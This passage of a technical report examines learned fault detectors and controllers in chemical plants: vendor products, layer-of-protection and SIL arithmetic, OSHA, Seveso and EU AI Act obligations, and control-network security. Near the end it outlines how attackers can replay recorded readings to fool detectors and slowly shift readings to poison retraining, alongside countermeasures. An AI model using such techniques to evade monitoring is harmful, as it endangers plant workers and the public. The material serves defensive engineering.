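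The most prominent is Experion Cognition, which Honeywell (2026) introduced in June and planned to sell from the third quarter as part of its control system, Experion PKS. Honeywell tested it in 2025 in a live plant at Borouge's Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reported that the trials "indicate the potential" for up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. These are projections, and the announcement does not state how long the trials ran, how the companies calculated the figures or which safeguards stayed in place. The claim to be the industry's first is also doubtful unless it refers to a whole control room, because a learned controller had been running the butadiene unit at Kawasaki since January 2023.

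Honeywell's most relevant figure for fault detection is that the program predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in several pilots. That lead time is useful where an operator needs at least 5 minutes to respond from the control room, the minimum that Bridges recommends. But the average may include cases with no warning. Honeywell also does not report how many predictions were false or how many incidents the program missed. Without these numbers, the lead time is no more informative than Azbil's claim of earlier detection.

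Descriptions of the program's authority differ. The launch announcement mentions "automated decisions" and agents that act on the operator's behalf. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* lists more modest functions for the first release, including alarm guidance, predictive alerts and the detection of faulty sensors. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, Honeywell's Graeme Laycock says that the program carries out changes the user has approved, and that the operator can pause it and review what it intends to do. His example is a malfunctioning sensor, for which the program can supply a calculated value to bring the process back to a steady state. The previous section described this response to a faulty thermometer. Laycock's account, which is more specific than the launch announcement, puts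 the program at the third degree of authority, where an operator approves each change.

Borouge arranged a separate trial with Yokogawa at Ruwais. Borouge (2025) described the trial's aim as predicting anomalies early enough to reduce the risk of unplanned shutdowns. Two suppliers are working on the same problem at the same site, which allows a rare direct comparison. Figures published by Borouge on false alarms, missed faults and warning times for both would be better evidence than either supplier's own.

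The Texas company ControlRooms launched four agents in September 2026. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a reprint of the company's press release, describes what each one does. The first is a learned detector in the sense used here, since it learns the normal relations among thousands of process variables and reports departures from them. The second suggests remedies, using operating procedures and engineering documents. The third records operators' observations, including spoken ones, and the fourth drafts summaries for the next shift. The release does not describe any of the agents as moving a valve.

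ControlRooms reports that its system runs at more than 30 plants and earns its customers tens of millions of dollars. The only specific amount it gives is one customer's projection of $25 million in additional earnings by 2030. The company promises fewer false positives but gives no rate. It says every alert and operator interaction makes the agents smarter, so a plant would have to keep retesting them.

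Emerson offers similar agents for its Ovation control system, which serves power and water plants. They run in the background, alert operators and act only with human approval. One looks for poorly performing control loops and sends recommendations to engineers for review.

No agent in these descriptions clearly has the authority to decide alone how to respond to an unrecognised fault. The language models that did have that authority acted on simulators, where Alhazmi counted how often they intervened needlessly. The suppliers' announcements give no comparable figure for a real plant, such as the share of suggested actions that operators rejected or later regretted.

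According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026), speakers on a panel considered the Middle East the furthest along in using industrial AI. They described North American companies as more cautious, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them. The speakers did not expect AI to replace process control systems.

Operator approval protects a plant only if the operator can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Yet Honeywell promotes Experion Cognition as helping less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, and letting each operator take on more responsibilities. An operator with less experience and more equipment to watch is less likely to notice that the program has identified the wrong sensor as faulty.

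## Safety standards, law and cybersecurity

Engineers judge whether a hazard has enough protection by estimating how often each safeguard would fail when needed. A learned detector could count as one of these safeguards, but the evidence needed for that is far beyond what any plant could collect. The detector can still be useful without being counted as a safeguard. How the law treats it depends mostly on how far the plant relies on it for safety.

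### Layer-of-protection analysis

In a layer-of-protection analysis, engineers take one accident scenario and estimate how often its first cause occurs. They multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a limit the company has set.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the methanol column's reflux pump stops and the pressure becomes dangerous after an hour. The company tolerates one column rupture per million years. The figures below are illustrative round numbers of the kind engineers use in these analyses.

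| Event or safeguard | Chance that the safeguard fails | Frequency per year if later safeguards fail too |
|---|---|---|
| Reflux pump stops | | 0.1 |
| Basic control system | No credit, since it cannot restart the pump | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator | 10% | 0.01 |
| Automatic trip | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Relief valve | 1% | 0.000001 |

Without the trip, the column would rupture once in 10,000 years, a hundred times more often than the company accepts. The trip therefore has to work in at least 99 of 100 cases.

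The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1% of cases, and the pair reduces the risk by a factor of 100. If a shared transmitter accounts for 3 of those 10 percentage points, both fail in about 3.5% of cases, and the factor falls below 30.

Layers can also share an operator. If a learned detector warns the person who also answers the pressure alarm, the warning and the alarm are one layer, because both fail if that person is busy, mistaken or out of the room. The detector gives the operator more time, which makes the 10% easier to achieve, but it does not add a second 10%.

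### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electronics or software, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. Both grade automatic safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the level depends on its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it has to act.

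| Level | Chance of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Demands without a miss that show the weakest value in the band, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 29,956 |

The methanol column's trip needs SIL 2, which means the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve must fail in less than 1% of the cases where it is needed. If the sensor and valve already fail in 0.6% of cases, a detector that replaced the logic would have to fail in less than 0.4%.

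IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction credited to anything outside the safety instrumented system. Engineers can credit a protective function in the basic control system with a risk reduction factor of at most ten unless they build it to the standard's requirements. A detector running on an ordinary server beside the historian therefore could not provide the missing factor of a hundred, however well it performed.

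### Could a learned detector earn the credit?

The last column of the table uses the same calculation as the 29-fault rule for trial operation. If a detector misses 1% of demands, it catches 299 in a row with a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A run of 299 without a miss therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 1%. The test needs 473 demands if the detector misses one, and 628 if it misses two. An annex to IEC 61508 on software with a long operating history gives nearly the same number, 300 demands for SIL 2. The annex assumes that the demands are independent, that they resemble those of future operation, and that someone would have noticed any failure.

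If reflux fails once every ten years, one column would take about 3,000 years to produce 299 demands, and fifty identical columns would take about 60 years. A simulator could produce them in an afternoon, but only for faults its engineers thought to include.

A conventional trip doesn't need 299 demands because engineers calculate its chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts. For a part that can fail unnoticed between tests,

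average chance of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × time between tests / 2

If a shutdown valve sticks about once in 100 years and technicians test it every year, the average chance that it is stuck when needed is 0.01 × 1 / 2, or 0.5%. The rate comes from records of many similar valves. Each test shows whether the valve is stuck, so the risk builds up only from the last test.

This method does not work for a learned detector's mistakes. A valve sticks at random, but a detector that has learned to ignore a pattern will ignore it every time. An annual test with an injected fault would confirm that the server and its connections work and that the detector still recognises that fault, but it would not show whether the detector misses patterns that nobody thought to inject. Ordinary software has the same problem, and the standards deal with it by requiring disciplined design, review and testing.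 These rely on a specification of what each part of the program should do, which nobody can write for the individual weights of a neural network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

Three features of learned detectors make the case for credit weaker still:

- Shared sensors. As the first section explained, a detector that reads the historian usually relies on the control loops' own instruments, so it is not an independent safeguard.
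- Retraining. A retrained detector is a new program, and its 299 demands start again from zero. A plant that retrains monthly would never finish the count.
- Unexplained errors. Engineers can work out in advance why a rate-of-change score misses a constant offset. For a large network they usually learn of a blind spot when it misses something, so they can't add a second safeguard to cover it.

False trips are a separate obstacle. A detector that scores the column every 30 seconds makes about 10.5 million decisions in ten years. To cause only one false trip in that time, it needs a false-positive rate of about one in ten million, ten thousand times lower than the 0.1% Blakely used. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 years of shadow running without a false trip.

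The analysis starts with the possible causes of accidents, and a learned controller is one of them. IEC 61511 does not allow engineers to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. To support even that figure, a learned controller would have to run for 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, without a dangerous failure. The one on the butadiene column at Yokkaichi has run for about four years, which supports only a rate below 0.75 dangerous failures a year. If a controller with that record ran the methanol column, and every problem with it could lead to the accident in the table, the estimated accident frequency would rise to 7.5 times the company's limit. That assumption is pessimistic, but without more operating hours the plant would need other evidence to replace it. Identical controllers at several sites could collect the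 hours faster.

### Voting with conventional sensors

One reply is to let a learned detector vote alongside conventional trips, so that safety never depends on it alone. Suppose a conventional trip misses 1% of demands and a learned detector misses 10%, and they fail independently. Leaving the valve aside, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Demands missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
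| Conventional trip alone | 1% | Rare |
| Either the trip or the detector can stop the plant | 0.1% | About 3 a day at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
| Both must agree | 11% | Very rare |
| Any two of two conventional channels and the detector | 0.2% | Rare |

Replacing the detector in the last arrangement with a third conventional channel would reduce the misses to 0.03%. If the detector in that arrangement missed everything, the plant would miss 2% of demands, which is outside SIL 2. A learned voter is worthwhile only where the conventional channels could fail together, for example because the same sticky liquid plugs all three pressure taps. A detector that infers the pressure from temperatures and flows would still work. Several learned detectors trained on the same records give much less diversity, because the same faults are missing from their training.

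The other reply is to use the detector outside the credited layers. A detector that notices a worn bearing in the reflux pump can reduce the number of pump failures. If the plant's records eventually show one failure every 20 years instead of one every 10, the first row of the analysis falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and every later row halves. Nobody has to prove the detector's failure probability, because the credit rests on the pump's record. The trip and the relief valve stay as they are, so a missed fault leaves the plant no worse protected than before, as long as maintenance staff do not cut back their inspections.

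### Guidance on AI in functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is the main international document on this subject. It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The learned controllers in Japan, which have independent interlocks, fall under the second use.

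TR 5469 also grades AI by its influence on safety. A program that makes decisions inside a safety function receives the most scrutiny. A program outside it can still matter if it makes the safety function act more often, as a poor learned controller would. A program isolated so that it cannot affect the safety function receives the least scrutiny. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it informs engineers but sets no requirements they could certify a detector against.

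A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to follow it, with requirements in the first part, guidance in the second and examples in the third. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series covers machine learning specifically, as well as how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Until the requirements are final, a company that wants to use a learned program in a safety function has to argue its case from general principles.

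### Process safety law in the US and the EU

In the US, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to processes that hold listed chemicals above set amounts, or at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable liquid or gas. A methanol column of moderate size can reach that amount. The standard does not mention AI, but several of its requirements affect a learned detector. The company must analyse the hazards and review the analysis every five years, write down operating limits and the steps for correcting a deviation, and maintain its sensors, alarms and interlocks.

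Management of change is the duty most likely to matter. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, the company must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who authorised it. It must also inform and train the affected workers before the change takes effect. A detector that only sends engineers a weekly list may not change the technology, equipment or procedures. But procedures change once operators have to respond to its alarms, and the technology changes once the detector moves a valve.

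The standard is less clear about retraining. It exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. If the specification is a limit on alarms and a set of past faults that every version must catch, a company could argue that a retrained detector meeting both requirements is a replacement in kind. An inspector might disagree, since the new version can behave differently on readings outside those tests. A cautious company would record each retraining as a change on a short standard form.

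The EU's Seveso III directive applies to sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. For methanol, its duties begin at 500 tonnes and become stricter at 5,000. Operators must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and have a written prevention policy, and those above the higher threshold must also submit a safety report. Before a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operator must review these documents and inform the authority of any updates. Replacing a trip with a learned program would clearly be such a modification, but adding a maintenance display would not. Letting a program change setpoints might be one, and the operator would need a hazard analysis to determine whether it could cause or worsen an accident.

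### The AI Act's high-risk class

The EU's AI Act applies its main technical requirements only to high-risk systems. An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and the first, a list of sensitive uses, probably does not apply to chemical plants. The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, but it does not name chemical production. A chemical site that also supplies heat to a town might have to check whether the list covers its heating system.

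The second way is through product law. The AI system must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. A column is pressure equipment if its maximum allowable pressure is more than 0.5 bar above atmospheric, and all but the less hazardous vessels need outside assessment. The laws also cover equipment for explosive atmospheres, such as gas detectors around a methanol unit.

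Whether a detector is a safety component depends partly on its stated purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, treats a component as having a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Programs used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

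The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, define a system's purpose by the supplier's instructions, technical documents and sales material. Advertising a detector as a way to prevent explosions may therefore make it high-risk, while selling the same program to save steam would not. The draft counts detecting abnormal behaviour that may lead to harm as a safety function. One example for pressure equipment is a program that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. The draft classifies this program as a safety component and does not prohibit it.

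Official examples for electricity grids show how hard it is to decide which detectors are high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* classes a detector as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown procedures. It excludes a program that warns the control centre of a coming outage, because the warning is only one precaution among several. These examples concern the Act's list of sensitive uses, so they apply to a column only by analogy. They support a good argument that an advisory detector backed by independent trips is not high-risk, though the Commission's draft on product law suggests that it is if its purpose is to prevent injury.

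The likely classification of several programs would be:

| Program | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detector that tells engineers when a condenser is fouling, to save energy | No |
| Detector sold to warn operators of dangerous pressure | Probably, if the column needs outside assessment |
| Learned controller that saves steam, with independent trips | Probably not, unless its failure would still endanger people |
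| Program that shuts off the steam to prevent an overpressure | Yes, if the column needs outside assessment |
| Program that protects people from a failing compressor | Yes, but the detailed rules will come from machinery law |

The law is harder to apply when a company builds its own detector for a column it bought 20 years ago. The Commission's draft includes add-ons and remote services, but the AI system still has to be part of a regulated product, and a program that reads the plant's data historian may not legally be part of the vessel. The company would need legal advice.

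A column has few moving parts and is not machinery, but its pumps and compressors are. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This seems to cover a detector that retrains itself, but it is less clear whether it covers one that engineers train once and then freeze. The July amendments to the AI Act moved machinery to a part of the Act where the Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

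The same date applies to high-risk systems in pressure equipment and explosive atmospheres, a year later than originally planned. The date for the list of sensitive uses is 2 December 2027. The duties will include risk management, control of training data, logs, human oversight and tests of accuracy and cybersecurity. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the amendments do not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. For now, the Act mainly requires a plant with an ordinary detector to take measures that support its staff's understanding of AI.

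### New connections into the control network

Many plants separate the control network from the office network so that an intruder on the office network cannot reach the valves. A learned detector often needs data from the control network and computing power from the office network. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries altogether, published voluntary guidance on this problem, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It recommends that the control network push data out to the AI system, so that the system has no lasting access to that network.

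How well this works depends on what the program is allowed to do. Offline analysis and advice need only outgoing data, which a plant can enforce with a device that physically transmits in one direction. A program that changes setpoints also needs a connection into the control network, whether or not an operator approves each change. The plant can avoid that connection by running the program inside the network, but then it has to update and secure the program there, and a supplier can no longer maintain it remotely without a new connection.

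In 2017, intruders installed malware, later called Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware could alter the shutdown logic. The intrusion was discovered after the plant tripped. The plant had a separate safety system, but the intruders found a network path to it. A learned program with access to both the control system and the safety system would create another such path.

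CISA and its partners advise companies to limit AI's active control of a plant without a human in the loop, and to ensure that every AI-enabled process can fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. They also state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such environments. This advice is stricter than EU law, which would allow a high-risk program to act if it met the requirements. The agencies' warning that staff may lose manual skills is especially relevant to the butadiene column, whose fallback is manual operation.

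The guidance also recommends adding the AI system's own failures to the plant's safety procedures. For example, if the connection to the detector breaks, the operator's screen may show no anomaly, just as it would for a healthy column, so the display needs to distinguish "no anomaly" from "no data". CISA and its partners also want companies to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. In the earlier calculation, this comparison showed that only half of a detector's flags were genuine.

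### Falsified readings

An attacker who can change sensor readings can attack the detector as well as the controller. The simplest method is to record a few hours of normal readings and replay them while changing the real process. The replayed readings have the right averages, noise and relations between sensors because they are real readings from earlier. In Blakely's tests of simulated attacks, neither the classical nor the neural detectors caught a replay at the moderate severity level.

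A small test signal can expose an attacker who replays old sensor readings. Suppose the control system moves the steam valve by random amounts too small to affect the product, and the tray temperature normally follows each move within a few minutes. If the attacker replays yesterday's readings, the temperatures will not match today's valve moves. This fails if the attacker can see the moves and calculate matching readings. A gauge that an operator reads on the column itself is harder to falsify over a network, and CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against such alternative sources.

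An intruder could exploit retraining by shifting a reading a little each week, so that the detector learns to accept values it would once have flagged, as it did with the fouled reboiler in the earlier example. Running the original detector alongside the retrained one protects against both tampering and fouling. Plants also need to protect the training data, because an intruder could use them to plan which readings to falsify.

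Letting the detector act on the plant gives attackers another target. If a learned program shuts off the steam whenever its score is high, an attacker can stop the plant by falsifying a few readings, without access to the valve. Repeated attacks force repeated restarts, when accidents are more likely. If the detector is only advisory, the same attack causes false alarms, which an operator can check against the gauge.
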